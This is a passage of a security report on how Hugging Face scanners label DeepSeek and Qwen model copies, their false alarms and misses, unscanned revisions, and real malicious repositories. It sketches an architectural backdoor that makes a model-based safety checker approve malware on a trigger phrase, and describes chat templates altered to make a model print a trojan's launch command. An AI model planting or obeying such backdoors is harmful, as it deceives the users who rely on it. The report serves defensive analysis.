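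The entries for older releases have similar gaps. In April 2025, Protect AI's *deepseek-ai / DeepSeek-V3* listed 19 revisions, six of them never scanned, though Guardian had scanned the release itself on 27 December 2024. DeepSeek also published distillations of R1, which are smaller Qwen and Llama models trained on R1's answers. For the 7-billion-weight Qwen version, Protect AI's *deepseek-ai / DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B* dates the scan of the release revision to 20 January 2025. In Protect AI's *deepseek-ai / DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B*, the revision with the same commit message is marked never scanned, but Guardian had scanned the upload before it and the revision after it. Protect AI's *deepseek-ai / Janus-Pro-7B*, on an image-and-text model, records a scan of the uploaded checkpoint on 27 January 2025 but no scan of the README change that followed.

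Most unscanned revisions were README edits or steps in a long upload, and none of these gaps suggests that DeepSeek hid anything. But a user who pins an unscanned revision has no result for it and must check the commit history to see whether a scanned revision contains the same code.

Insights DB does not appear to have a record for V4. A scan of the first V4-Pro files would soon have been out of date because, according to vLLM's *DeepSeek V4 Pro*, those were preview weights, which DeepSeek has since replaced with an official release labelled 0813. The new version adds a module that speeds up text generation and has its own section in config.json.

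### What scanners make of repository code

A scan date also doesn't show how closely the scanner examined the Python code. The best evidence on this comes from Siddiq and colleagues, who studied all the repositories they could find on five model hubs. They counted a repository as having custom code if it had the custom_code tag or contained a Python file with a name that the loading libraries look for. By this definition, 1.74% of repositories on Hugging Face (36,697 of 2,107,935) and 4.65% on Alibaba's ModelScope had custom code.

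The number of new Hugging Face repositories with custom code rose to 3,405 in January 2025, which Siddiq and colleagues connect with the release of R1. It peaked at 4,898 in April, which they attribute to Meta's Llama 4 and to Qwen3. The R1 explanation is plausible, since people were copying the model along with its Python code. But Qwen3 came out on 29 April, too late to account for much of that month's total.

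A repository may contain many scripts that never run when a user loads the model. The researchers therefore traced which functions call which others, starting from the files that Transformers opens first. This reduced 128,487 Python files across the five hubs to 67,009 that could run during loading. They then examined these files with four tools, and the results for Hugging Face were:

| Tool | What it looks for | Repositories flagged | Most frequent finding |
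|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit | Unsafe habits in Python code | 2,824 (7.70%) | "assert" statements (78% of findings) |
| Semgrep | Patterns associated with vulnerabilities | 1,691 (4.60%) | NumPy used in PyTorch code (42%) |
| CodeQL | Unsafe flows of data through a program | 1,894 (5.16%) | Comparisons that might leak a secret through timing (98%) |
| YARA | Signatures of malware and file types | 2,562 (6.98%) | Signature of a 3D graphics format (83%) |

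These percentages do not measure how much of the code is malicious. An assert statement checks that a condition holds and is normally harmless, and a match for a graphics format's signature in a language model's code is most likely a coincidence. Many of the alerts about passwords and secrets are probably mistaken too, because model code has many variables named "token", a word that security tools associate with login credentials. Semgrep's less frequent findings are more worrying. It reported pickle use in PyTorch code 1,557 times and calls to eval, which runs text as code, 494 times. These findings mostly reflect careless programming, but an attacker could exploit such code. The YARA results contained no clear evidence of malware.

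Siddiq and colleagues also scanned the repositories with ClamAV, PickleScan and two similar tools, ModelScan and ModelAudit, all of which examine model files. None of them reported anything in the code that could run during loading, which is the most relevant result for the labels on the Hub. There may have been nothing malicious to find, but the researchers point out that these tools mainly look for payloads inside saved model files, so they would probably have missed a malicious modeling_deepseek.py as well. The test did not include Guardian or JFrog's scanner, which may do better.

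A clean PickleScan or ClamAV result on a repository like DeepSeek-OCR is therefore weak evidence about its five Python files. HiddenLayer's manual review is stronger evidence about R1, because its researchers read the code that users would run.

### Architectural backdoors

Protect AI also identifies architectural neural backdoors as a risk in this kind of code. An architectural backdoor is in the network's design, the sequence of calculations that turns an input into an output, whereas a learned backdoor is in the weights. For R1, that sequence is in modeling_deepseek.py.

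Suppose that a company uses a language model to check whether programs are safe to install. At each step, a language model gives every possible next token a score, and the software usually picks one with a high score. For a certain malicious program, the model scores "unsafe" at 12 and "safe" at 9, so it answers "unsafe". An attacker now adds two lines to the modeling file. The first sets a number, *t*, to 1 if the input contains a secret phrase and to 0 if it doesn't. The second changes the score for "safe":

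new score = old score + 100 × *t*

Without the phrase, *t* is 0 and the model behaves exactly as before, so no ordinary test can reveal the change. If the malicious program contains the phrase in a comment, the score for "safe" becomes 109 and the model approves the program.

This backdoor does not open files, start programs or contact a server, so a scanner that searches for dangerous functions will not detect it. The weights are unchanged, so their hashes still match the originals. Further training would remove or weaken many learned backdoors but have little effect on this one, because the added lines outweigh any scores the weights produce. To find it, someone has to read the modeling file and ask why each calculation is there, preferably with the developer's technical report at hand. In a file of a thousand lines or more, a skilled attacker could disguise the addition much better than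 in this example.

Transformers has built-in support for R1, so users don't have to run the Python code in the model's repository. If trust_remote_code is off, R1 runs on the library's code, as Qwen3 does, and many developers read and use that code.

### What "no backdoors" can mean

Whether a file scan can rule out a backdoor depends on the kind of backdoor and where it would be, so Protect AI's finding of "no backdoors" doesn't cover everything R1 might do.

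Guardian checks network designs stored in model files, as in TensorFlow's format, for backdoors. R1's weight files do not contain a network design, so an architectural backdoor could only have been in the Python code. Protect AI reported no concerns in the code, and HiddenLayer saw nothing overtly malicious, but neither described checking the network's calculations line by line.

Martin and colleagues at HiddenLayer used ShadowGenes, the company's tool for tracing a model's ancestry, on a Qwen-based distillation of R1 that Microsoft had converted for use on PCs. They found repeating patterns in its design very similar to those in Llama, Mistral and other open models. This makes a crude alteration less likely in that version, but ShadowGenes is meant to identify model families, and the distillation does not use R1's own modeling file.

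The scan could not reveal a learned backdoor in R1's 163 weight files either. *Protect DeepSeek model deployments with Protect AI and Amazon Bedrock*, by Raina, Zhang and colleagues, including two Protect AI employees, describes a separate product, Recon, for testing a model's answers. Recon sends a model hundreds of known attack prompts and records its responses, but these prompts are unlikely to include a backdoor's secret trigger. Protect AI and HiddenLayer both found that such prompts easily got R1 to ignore its restrictions, but these jailbreak findings concern the model's answers, not its files.

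## Community copies: warnings, clean results and missing scans

In the early 2025 announcement that cleared the official R1, Protect AI also warned about copies of DeepSeek's models. Guardian had begun to find fine-tuned variants that could run arbitrary code on loading or had suspicious architectural patterns. Protect AI marked these variants "UNSAFE" or "SUSPICIOUS" on the Hub and promised further analysis. It did not name the variants or say how many there were, so readers could not check the findings or judge how common the problem was. Protect AI did not report that any of the files had harmed a user.

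Six of the Insights DB records for individual copies are examples of such warnings. They were not randomly sampled, so they can't be used to estimate how common dangerous files are among DeepSeek or Qwen copies. Across the whole Hub, Protect AI had counted 352,000 unsafe or suspicious issues in 51,700 models by 1 April 2025.

### Six records in Insights DB

Four of the six models have the threat code PAIT-PYTCH-101 and the label Suspicious:

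- Palo Alto Networks' *ygaci / Text-Style-Transfer-Finetuning-DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B-bnb-4bit-unsloth* covers a fine-tune of the 70-billion-weight Llama model that DeepSeek trained on R1's answers. Judging by the name, the uploader started from a 4-bit version by Unsloth and trained it to rewrite text in a different style. Guardian last scanned it on 31 March 2025.
- Palo Alto Networks' *RuizheChen / Qwen2_5_32B_ColdStart_Temporal_GroundQA_Grounding* covers a fine-tune of the 32-billion-weight Qwen2.5, last scanned on 4 July 2025.
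- Palo Alto Networks' *molla202 / Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct-Gensyn-Swarm-barky_invisible_hippo* covers a fine-tune of one of the smallest Qwen2.5 models, last scanned on 23 October 2025.
- Palo Alto Networks' *vinhnguyenxu / OpenR1-Distill-Qwen3-8B-Medical* covers a version of Qwen3-8B for medical reasoning, last scanned on 30 November 2025.

The fifth model comes from a much better-known account, the Keras organisation, which publishes models for the Keras library. Keras converted it from a version of Qwen2.5 that Alibaba had trained for mathematics. According to Palo Alto Networks' *keras / qwen2.5_math_instruct_7b_en*, Guardian scanned it on 26 February 2026 and labelled it Unsafe, with the code PAIT-KERAS-301.

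The sixth is a fine-tune of DeepSeek's smallest distillation, a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights. Protect AI's *ou474747 / DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B-rl-sft-cot…* labels it Safe, from a scan on 16 June 2025. The model's full, much longer name appears to list training settings, including a learning rate of 0.000002 and three passes through the data. The label is not evidence of what the model learned from that training. The uploader is no better known than those of the four suspicious models.

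### What the threat codes mean

The middle part of a threat code gives the file format: PKL for plain pickle files, PYTCH for PyTorch, KERAS for Keras and TF for TensorFlow. The number identifies the finding. In these records, numbers in the 100s mean code that would run when the model loads, and numbers in the 300s mean code that would run when someone uses the model.

Palo Alto Networks' *ScanMe / Models*, the record of what appears to be a test repository, shows several codes side by side. Together with the company's explanations of single codes, it gives this picture:

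| Code | What Guardian found | When the code would run | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIT-PKL-100 | Malicious code in a pickle | On loading | Unsafe |
| PAIT-PYTCH-100 | Arbitrary code in a PyTorch file | On loading | Unsafe |
| PAIT-PYTCH-101 | Suspicious code in a PyTorch file | On loading | Suspicious |
| PAIT-KERAS-100 | A Lambda layer with no malicious code | On loading | Suspicious |
| PAIT-KERAS-101 | A Lambda layer with arbitrary code | On loading | Unsafe |
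| PAIT-KERAS-301 | A layer that is not on the standard list | In use | Unsafe |
| PAIT-TF-301 | An unsafe operation in a TensorFlow model | In use | Unsafe |

For PyTorch, 100 is a more serious finding than 101, but for Keras the reverse is true. Since the last digit doesn't reliably indicate severity, users have to read the description and the label.

Protect AI labels a plain pickle suspicious when it contains code that will run on loading and includes a suspicious operator, but Guardian has not conclusively found the code malicious. An unsafe pickle falls under PAIT-PKL-100, and Palo Alto Networks' *PAIT PKL 100* warns that loading it will execute any "malicious instructions" that someone has inserted. The two PyTorch codes almost certainly follow the same division, since their descriptions differ only in the words "suspicious" and "arbitrary".

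For pickle files, the label mostly indicates how certain Guardian's detection is. A suspicious file could contain a real attack that Guardian's rules missed, or an ordinary function that an attacker could also use. Protect AI asks the model's creator to correct the problem or explain in the release notes why the operator is legitimate. Without that explanation, someone has to inspect the file.

The Unsafe label on the Qwen2.5-Math conversion has a different cause. Palo Alto Networks' *PAIT KERAS 301* explains that Guardian compares the name of every layer in a Keras model with a list of Keras's standard layers and reports any that are not on it. The standard layers include Dense, which multiplies its input by a table of weights. A large language model also needs more specialised layers, which developers usually write themselves.

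A .keras file records such a custom layer's name and settings but not its Python code, so the user has to load the code from elsewhere before Keras can rebuild the model. An attacker could put malicious code in a Python file in the same repository and persuade the user to run it with trust_remote_code. But if the code comes from a library the user has installed, the name in the file adds no danger beyond that of the library.

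The second situation seems much more likely for a model from the Keras organisation. Other models from well-known publishers receive the same warning. Palo Alto Networks' *google / gemma-2-9b-keras* gives the same warning code and Unsafe label to a model in Google's account, and Palo Alto Networks' *keras / clip_vit_g_14_laion2b_s12b_b42k* does so for the Keras organisation's copy of an image-and-text model. None of these records mentions malicious code, and Guardian seems to be flagging a normal way of building large models in Keras.

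A Lambda layer lets a developer put a custom operation directly in a Keras model. According to Palo Alto Networks' *PAIT KERAS 100*, such a layer will execute code when the model loads, but Guardian rates the model only Suspicious if it finds nothing malicious in that code. Yet it rates a model Unsafe if the file has a custom layer but not the layer's code. This may be because Guardian can inspect the Lambda layer's code but not code that the user will supply later. Given these ratings, a user can't assume that an Unsafe model is more dangerous than a Suspicious one in another format.

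### The file behind the PyTorch warnings

Insights DB does not name the file behind any of the four PyTorch warnings. The most likely candidate is training_args.bin, a small file that the Transformers training program writes alongside the weights to record settings such as the learning rate and the number of passes through the data. Transformers saves this file with PyTorch's save function, which uses pickle, so a scanner would report a problem in it under a PyTorch code.

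A repository can therefore have all its weights in safetensors and still contain a pickle. Protect AI's *syssec-utd / py39-pylingual-v1-statement* shows this for an unrelated model that Guardian labelled Suspicious in March 2025. The repository held nine files: a safetensors file with the weights, seven text files with settings, vocabulary and documentation, and training_args.bin. Only training_args.bin would normally be a pickle, so it very probably caused the warning.

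Hugging Face's *my_test_model / training_args.bin* lists the eight imports in an ordinary file of this kind, including the class that holds the training settings, a class for the type of processor and several for options such as the learning-rate schedule. Python needs these imports to rebuild the settings, and none of them is a function for running commands or opening network connections.

Other training_args.bin files contain an import that is harder to judge. In Hugging Face's *llmguard / model / injection_classifier*, the file list of a small application, the Hub marks training_args.bin as Unsafe and the neighbouring configuration, tokenizer and safetensors files as Safe. The ten imports in the unsafe file include getattr, a built-in Python function that takes an object and a name and returns whatever the object has under that name. Two calls show why a scanner might object:

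- `getattr(SchedulerType, "LINEAR")` returns a harmless training option.
- `getattr(os, "system")` returns the function that runs operating-system commands.

The import list contains only getattr in both cases. To tell them apart, a scanner has to follow the pickle's instructions and work out which arguments getattr will receive. A tool that checks only names must either flag many harmless files or let some dangerous ones through.

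Users can receive this warning without doing anything unusual. In *This model has one file that has been marked as unsafe*, a post on Hugging Face's forum, a beginner describes following a Transformers tutorial to train DistilBERT, a small language model, to answer multiple-choice questions. The training went well, but the Hub then showed a warning about training_args.bin on the model's page.

Some evidence suggests that the uploaders of two of the four flagged copies used the same kind of training program. According to *OpenR1 Distill Qwen3 8B Medical* from Featherless, a company that runs open models for customers, the medical model was trained with TRL on two sets of medical reasoning examples. TRL, a Hugging Face library, builds on the Transformers training program and normally saves the same settings file. Hugging Face's *OpenR1-Distill-Qwen3-8B-Math / training_args.bin* shows that a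 similarly named mathematics model from a different account contains such a file.

Featherless' *molla202/Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct-Gensyn-Swarm-barky_invisible_hippo* (2025) names TRL for the small Qwen2.5 model too. That model started from a copy of Qwen in the account of Gensyn, a company that organises training across many people's computers. The animal name at the end of the title probably identifies one participant. If Gensyn's shared training script saves the file that Guardian flags, every participant's copy would receive the same warning, and this one harmless step could add thousands of repositories to a count of flagged ones.

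The evidence is weaker for the other two. Unsloth users often train with TRL, so training_args.bin is plausible for the 70-billion-weight model, but the 32-billion-weight model's name doesn't indicate how it was trained. Either repository might instead contain weights in pickle format or a saved training state for resuming an interrupted run. Planted malicious code would produce the same label, so training_args.bin is only an inferred explanation in all four cases.

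The file list on the Hub shows which file caused a warning, with a scan result for each file and the imports of each pickle. If training_args.bin is the only flagged file, most people can ignore the warning, since Transformers does not open that file when loading a model for use. Opening it directly, for example to see the uploader's settings, could be dangerous. An uploader who wants to remove the warning can delete the file without affecting the model.

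The Safe label on the 1.5-billion-weight DeepSeek fine-tune fits this explanation. Its uploader may have left out training_args.bin, or the file may have contained only imports that Guardian accepts. Two equally harmless fine-tunes could receive different labels because of a leftover settings file.

### Revisions marked "Never scanned"

Some pages in Insights DB have the words "Never Scanned" at the top, even for very popular models. In three such cases, the list of revisions further down the page gives a different impression:

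| Repository | Revisions listed | Never scanned | Latest scan of the newest revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 19 | 6 | About April 2025 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 13 | 7 | 21 November 2025 |
| bartowski's GGUF copy of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 20 | 18 | 8 March 2025 |

The status at the top of the page probably applies only to the revision in the URL. Someone who follows a link to an old revision would see "Never Scanned" even though Guardian had scanned the repository's current files.

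Protect AI shows that all six unscanned revisions of DeepSeek-V3 come from the original upload. DeepSeek used a tool for uploading large folders, which split the upload into several commits with the same message. Each of these commits left the repository incomplete. Few people would have used one, because a model with missing weight files doesn't load properly. Guardian scanned the last upload revision and everything after it.

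A Git revision contains the entire repository, not just the latest change. If a developer adds a weight file in one commit and edits the README in the next, the second revision still contains the weight file. A scan of the second revision can therefore cover that file even if Guardian skipped the first one.

According to Protect AI's *Qwen / Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct*, Guardian never scanned the revision in which Alibaba uploaded the model folder, nor several later changes to the configuration and tokenizer settings. Alibaba released Qwen2.5 in September 2024, a month before Guardian joined the Hub, so most of these commits came before scanning began. Guardian later scanned some of the model's existing revisions, including one of the newer ones on 15 October 2024 and four older ones on 12 November.

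The scan of the newest revision, on 21 November 2025, may also have been part of a wider effort, since Guardian's latest scans of Qwen3-0.6B, Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-OCR have the same date. This suggests that Guardian sometimes rescans many repositories together, whether or not their owners have changed anything. If so, an old revision marked "Never scanned" may still get a result long after its upload.

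The GGUF copy by bartowski, a well-known uploader of compressed models, has the highest proportion of unscanned revisions. Most of the gaps again come from how the files were uploaded. Protect AI's *bartowski / DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B-GGUF* lists a separate commit for each compressed version, from about 2 bits per weight up to the full 32. Guardian skipped all these commits but scanned a revision from shortly afterwards, on 20 January 2025, when the files were in place. It also skipped a later commit, "Update prompt format", which may have changed only the README or also the text that the model receives. In March, Guardian scanned the next revision, which added a licence and includes that change.

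A user should therefore check the newest revision before calling a repository unscanned. But an earlier unscanned revision can matter if the owner later removed or replaced a file. Suppose an attacker uploads a malicious pickle on Monday and deletes it on Tuesday, and Guardian scans only Tuesday's revision. The repository looks clean, but anyone who downloaded Monday's revision has the malicious file.

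These lists, like the one for DeepSeek-OCR, give only dates, so the user has to open a revision's result to see its label.

### Matching a result to a downloaded file

To use a scan result properly, a person needs to know which revision they have. The procedure is roughly as follows:

1. Find the commit hash. Hugging Face's download library keeps each revision in a folder named after its hash, inside a folder called "snapshots". Programs that use the library, including Transformers, normally do the same.
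2. Look for that hash in the repository's history on the Hub and in the list of revisions in Insights DB.
3. If Guardian scanned that revision, open its result. The label on the repository's main page may belong to a newer one.
4. If Guardian did not scan it, compare the files with those in a scanned revision, using their SHA-256 hashes.

The Hub shows the SHA-256 hash of each large file on that file's page. Hugging Face lists the settings file of the Qwen3-8B mathematics model with the short commit hash 49566be and a SHA-256 hash that begins with 7dd1d2a6. The word "verified" beside the commit refers to its digital signature, not a malware scan.

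Someone who downloaded one of bartowski's 4-bit files on the day it appeared has a revision with no scan result. They can calculate the file's SHA-256 hash, with `sha256sum` on Linux or `Get-FileHash` on Windows, and compare it with the hash in the revision that Guardian scanned in March. If the hashes match, the March result applies to their file. Otherwise, bartowski has replaced the file since that scan, and the result doesn't apply.

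This comparison has to cover every file that the user's software will open. A model with unchanged weights can have a new configuration, chat template or Python file, any of which may affect what runs. The Hub stores small text files directly in Git and does not list a SHA-256 hash for them as it does for large files, but its commit history shows which lines have changed.

Someone who downloaded a single file through a browser usually has no commit hash, so the SHA-256 hash is the best starting point if the file is still online for comparison. KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) recommends writing down both hashes when downloading, giving everyone on a team that exact file and checking each new version. It adds that a matching hash proves only that the file has not changed.

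### Malicious copies under the Qwen name

None of the six records is evidence of an attack, but other researchers confirmed attacks under the Qwen name in autumn 2026. The larger campaign offered what looked like small test versions of Qwen2. Antipov (2026), in *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену*, reports that Pluto Security found 31 malicious repositories in seven accounts. The attacker targeted servers with graphics cards, whose owners run models through the programs Xinference and GPUStack.

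The most popular repository, MENXIANGYU/qwen2-tiny, contained no model. It relied on trust_remote_code to run a Python script, which installed a program that mined cryptocurrency for the attacker. The script disguised the miner as a Linux system process, restarted it whenever it stopped and removed any competing miners. Some versions also gave the attacker remote control of the machine, so deleting the miner would not necessarily have ended the attacker's access.

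By 28 October, qwen2-tiny had 28,412 downloads, out of more than 32,000 for the whole campaign. These numbers do not show how many servers the attacker infected, because a download alone did not run the script and automated systems often download small test models repeatedly. Pluto Security estimated that the attacker's main wallet had received about $5,000.

The Hub's automatic checks did not detect the repository that installed a miner. Antipov explains that Guardian and JFrog's scanner looked for known malware and dangerous file formats, and missed what the Python code did. Siddiq and colleagues had suspected the same weakness in other scanners. Guardian does, however, label the Keras organisation's Qwen conversion Unsafe because of a layer's name.

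Within days of Hugging Face and ModelScope deleting the accounts from the first wave, 19 new repositories appeared. The attacker later published a version with a script that could break out of a container and take over the host server. This weakens the usual advice to load unfamiliar models in a container, at least for containers with broad permissions. When Antipov's article appeared on 31 October, Hugging Face had blocked the main model, but a copy in another account was still available.

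A month later, Düzgün found five malicious GGUF models, four of which had Qwen in their names. According to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026), Huihui-Qwen3.5-9B-abliterated-GGUF had 1,488 downloads and three "cyber uncensored" models had 482 between them, for a total of 1,970. The attackers combined working models with altered chat templates, and also hid a Windows trojan in the 9B model's file.

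That model shows why the revision matters. KIberblick explains that the uploader, Mir2k, first published the model with a normal template and added the malicious one on 26 November. People who downloaded an earlier revision have the trojan on their disk but not the template that tells the model to print the command for starting it. Mir2k had also created twelve empty repositories named after models expected soon, such as Qwen4-27B, so an early scan of one of those would have covered only an empty folder.

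Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories by 29 November, but this did not remove copies on other sites. KIberblick found that Ollama, another site for downloading local models, still offered timdedid/qwen3-1.7b-cyber that day, with 173 downloads. KIberblick identified the model from its manifest, a short list of its files and their hashes, without downloading the model itself. One SHA-256 hash matched that of a malicious file in Düzgün's analysis.

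Neither Antipov nor Düzgün reports a malicious copy presented as DeepSeek. Düzgün's result is useful evidence for GGUF files because the scan covered every public model repository on the Hub on 26 November 2026. But the scan could find only models that were still online and matched its detection rules. The result also provides little evidence about DeepSeek copies in pickle format or with their own Python code, which is how the fake Qwen2 models carried their miner.

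## JFrog's review of flagged models: false alarms and missed threats

Guardian's warnings on DeepSeek and Qwen copies are a tiny part of its results for the whole Hub. By 1 April 2025, Protect AI had scanned 4.47 million model versions in 1.41 million repositories and found 352,000 unsafe or suspicious issues in 51,700 models. It did not report how many were attacks. Four weeks earlier, JFrog had announced that more than 96% of the Hub models marked "unsafe" because of pickle scanning were false positives.

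Nearly all of Protect AI's 51,700 models may be harmless, but JFrog's percentage isn't enough to establish that, because the two companies counted different sets of models and disagree about what a scanner should flag.

### Flagged models across the Hub

If each of the 51,700 models is one repository, Guardian had flagged about 3.7% of the repositories it had scanned. The average flagged model had 6.8 issues, each of which is a single finding. Protect AI does not say whether it counts the same file again in every revision. If it does, one leftover settings file could be counted as many issues.

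In an older count, Protect AI ran ModelScan, its open-source scanner, on more than 400,000 Hub models and found that 3,354 of them, about 0.8%, could run code when loaded or used. Hugging Face's own scans had not marked 1,347 of these as unsafe. Guardian checks for more kinds of threat than ModelScan, so the increase from 0.8% to 3.7% doesn't mean that dangerous models became more common.

Neither Protect AI nor its new owner, Palo Alto Networks, seems to have published newer totals. In October 2025, Palo Alto Networks' *Prisma AIRS Powering Secure AI Innovation* still linked to the April announcement to support its statement that it scans "millions of models". The Hub has since grown to almost 3.3 million public model repositories, more than twice as many as Guardian had scanned as of the April announcement.

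### What JFrog counted

JFrog analysed all the models on the Hub that pickle scanning had labelled "unsafe" and found that more than 96% were harmless. The text of the announcement does not give the number of models or explain how JFrog confirmed that a model was harmless. If JFrog relied on its own scanner, which seems likely, any attack that the scanner missed would have counted as a false alarm and raised the percentage.

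In its press release from the same day, JFrog (2025) uses the number differently, saying that its scanner eliminates more than 96% of the false positives that other scanners produce. If a scanner flags 1,000 models, 500 of them harmless, and JFrog's scanner clears 480 of those 500, it has eliminated 96% of the false positives, although only half of the original warnings were false. JFrog makes both claims in the longer announcement, but its description of the analysis there clearly refers to the share of flagged models that were harmless.

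The press release also reports 25 malicious models that no other scanner on the Hub had identified as malicious, "based on our evaluation". It does not name them, so outsiders can't check the number.

### How JFrog judges embedded code

JFrog describes its method as a sequence of four steps:

1. Find any code embedded in the model file. JFrog argues that most scanners stop here.
2. Extract the code and decompile it. A Keras Lambda layer, for instance, contains compiled Python that Keras has encoded as text, so the scanner has to decode it and turn it back into readable Python.
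3. Convert the result into a standard form, so that the scanner can examine each function call in context.
4. Discard the findings in which the code does something harmless, and report the rest.

JFrog's *Detecting Malicious AI Models* tells customers that Hugging Face may flag a model that JFrog clears, and that JFrog may flag one that Hugging Face clears. Its list of scanned formats does not include safetensors.

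JFrog's example of a false positive is a file in ScanMe/Models called THIS_MODEL_IS_BENIGN_ANY_DETECTION_IS_AN_FP.pkl. An attacker could choose that name too, so the evidence has to come from the code. The scanners had objected to this line:

`_var7814 = getattr(Detect, 'forward')`

Detect is part of YOLO, a family of models that find objects in images, and forward is the function that runs its calculations. The line only retrieves that function. getattr is harmless here because of its arguments, as it is with the training options in training_args.bin.

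The second example, zpbrent/transfo-xl, is a model that the Hub had marked safe. Its pickle contains this line:

`_var0 = getattribute_from_module(AutoTokenizer, 'from_pretrained')`

The Transformers library function getattribute_from_module looks up an item by name, much as getattr does. Here it retrieves from_pretrained, which downloads and loads files from a repository. The pickle uses from_pretrained to fetch a second model, zpbrent/reuse, which runs a command on the user's computer. A scanner that examines only the first file detects no dangerous command. The owner could also change the second repository after the first had passed its scan.

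JFrog calls the second model malicious. Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun (2026) show in *ShadowPickle* that its command, `touch HACKED`, only creates an empty file named HACKED. The model appears to be a researcher's demonstration.

The third example is MustEr/vgg16_light, a Keras model with a Lambda layer that runs `os.system('calc.exe')`. This opens the Windows calculator, which is harmless but proves that the model can run any command its author chooses. The Hub labelled the model only suspicious because the scanners had detected the layer without checking whether the code inside was malicious.

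JFrog counts this as a false negative, which is debatable because users did receive a warning. JFrog argues that people ignore the "suspicious" label because more than 28,000 models had it, including a legitimate one with 3 million downloads a month. This is plausible, but JFrog offers no data on how users respond to the label.

JFrog therefore counts demonstrations that do no damage as malicious models. The 25 missed models may include some of these demonstrations, and perhaps some models that other scanners had already labelled suspicious.

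### Whether harmless code deserves a warning

Guardian, by contrast, flags any ability to run arbitrary code, "regardless of intent", because attackers can disguise what their code does. Protect AI adds that some attacks use functions from libraries already on the victim's computer, and others combine several steps that each look harmless. JFrog's own example, the transfo-xl model, does both, which supports Protect AI's caution.

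Many legitimate models also contain code, so warning about every model that contains it produces false alarms. A company that wants to block every unfamiliar program may accept them, but the warning is little help to a student who wants to know whether one download is dangerous.

These principles also differ on what counts as a scanner's mistake. In their 2024 study, Casey and colleagues examined 13,466 model files saved with methods that can run code. Hugging Face's scanner had flagged 5,137 of them, or 38%. Under a strict version of Protect AI's principle, the other 8,329 are all missed threats. If only malicious code counts as a threat, most are probably ordinary models that the scanner was right to pass.

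This is one reason JFrog's 96% can't be applied to Protect AI's totals. The result, about 2,070 dangerous models out of 51,700, would be meaningless. JFrog examined models that pickle scanning had labeled "unsafe", while Protect AI's total includes other formats and models that were only suspicious. If JFrog's count of 28,000 suspicious models is comparable, suspicious models made up more than half of that total. Many of Guardian's warnings are also correct in the sense that the file can run code.

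The percentage can't be applied to DeepSeek and Qwen copies either. JFrog attributes many of the false alarms to getattr and gives an image model as its example, while warnings on language models often concern a file other than the weights. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Christou and colleagues, 2025) reports fine-tunes of Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 whose uploaders had added a pickle file of training settings. This fits the likely explanation for the Guardian warnings on such copies. Nobody appears to have checked a random sample of flagged DeepSeek or Qwen copies, so their false-positive rate is unknown.

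Each company's principle also suits the products it sells. JFrog's paid catalog, which shows customers the decompiled code, is more attractive when other scanners have a high error rate. A product that blocks flagged models seems more useful when Guardian flags more of them.

### Different verdicts on the same file

Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2025), in *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*, tested the Hub's scanners on files whose contents they knew. With Hugging Face's permission, they uploaded working exploits along with harmless models for comparison. The malicious files opened a command shell, a program that accepts operating-system commands. Some of the results were:

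| File | Guardian | JFrog | Label on the Hub |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keras model without a Lambda layer | No issue | No issue | Safe |
| Keras model with a Lambda layer that does nothing | Suspicious | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| .keras model with a Lambda layer that opens a shell | No issue | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| .keras model that names a Python function as a layer | Unsafe | No issue | Unsafe |
| Two exploits in the skops format | No issue | Not a model | Safe |

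The harmless Lambda layer directly tested JFrog's method, and the scanner failed. JFrog's report described malicious code that was not in the file. JFrog had criticised other scanners for flagging every Lambda layer, yet it gave this one a more severe label than Guardian did. Guardian called the harmless layer suspicious but found no issue with the layer that opened a shell, which it should have caught under its own principle.

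The model configuration in the fourth row listed subprocess.run, a Python function that starts other programs, as a layer of the network. Vulnerable versions of Keras ran it while loading the model. JFrog's scanner missed this exploit, but Guardian caught it with PAIT-KERAS-301, the rule that also led to the Unsafe label on the Keras organisation's Qwen2.5-Math conversion. Protect AI had updated its rules after learning of this vulnerability, so Guardian may not catch exploits of new ones.

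When scanners return different results, the Hub displays the most severe label. One scanner can catch a threat that another misses, but a single false alarm is also enough to label a harmless model Unsafe. The rule doesn't help when no scanner can analyze the format. Hugging Face introduced skops, a format for models built with the scikit-learn library, as a safer alternative to pickle. The Hub labeled both skops exploits Safe.

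The test used only a few handmade files, so it can't show how often such errors occur on the Hub. The labels do seem to influence people, however. Digregorio and colleagues also surveyed 53 people who had loaded or shared models, and 39 said they would feel more comfortable loading one from a hub with security scanners.

### Independent measurements of false alarms

JFrog's 96% is the share of flagged models that are harmless, whereas a false-positive rate is normally the share of harmless files that a scanner flags. Because attacks are rare, JFrog's measure can be very high even when the false-positive rate is low. For example, if 4 models in 10,000 are malicious and a scanner flags all 4 along with 6.3% of the harmless ones, it flags about 630 harmless models, and more than 99% of its warnings are false.

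The 6.3% comes from a test by Kellas and colleagues. They collected 252 popular harmless models from the Hub and 84 malicious ones, most of which earlier research had found there. Using the same files, Ali and Case (2026), in *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, compared more scanners with their own, ModelShield. The two studies together give these results:

| Tool | Harmless models flagged or blocked (of 252) | Malicious models missed (of 84) |
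|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 16 | 9 |
| PickleScan | 16 | 5 |
| ModelAudit | 91 | 2 |
| PyTorch's weights-only loading | 95 | 0 |
| ModelShield | 0 | 37 |

PyTorch's default, weights-only loading, relies on an allowlist rather than a scanner. It stopped every attack in this test but also blocked more than a third of the harmless models.

ModelShield loads the model in an isolated environment and monitors its system calls. It reports a model only if it observes harmful behaviour, which explains both its lack of false alarms and many of its misses. Of the 37 models it missed, 23 ran without doing anything harmful, and 16 of these only printed a message. Whether those count as missed threats depends on which side one takes in the disagreement between JFrog and Protect AI. Four others needed Windows, but ModelShield runs on Linux, so it would probably miss JFrog's calculator example too.

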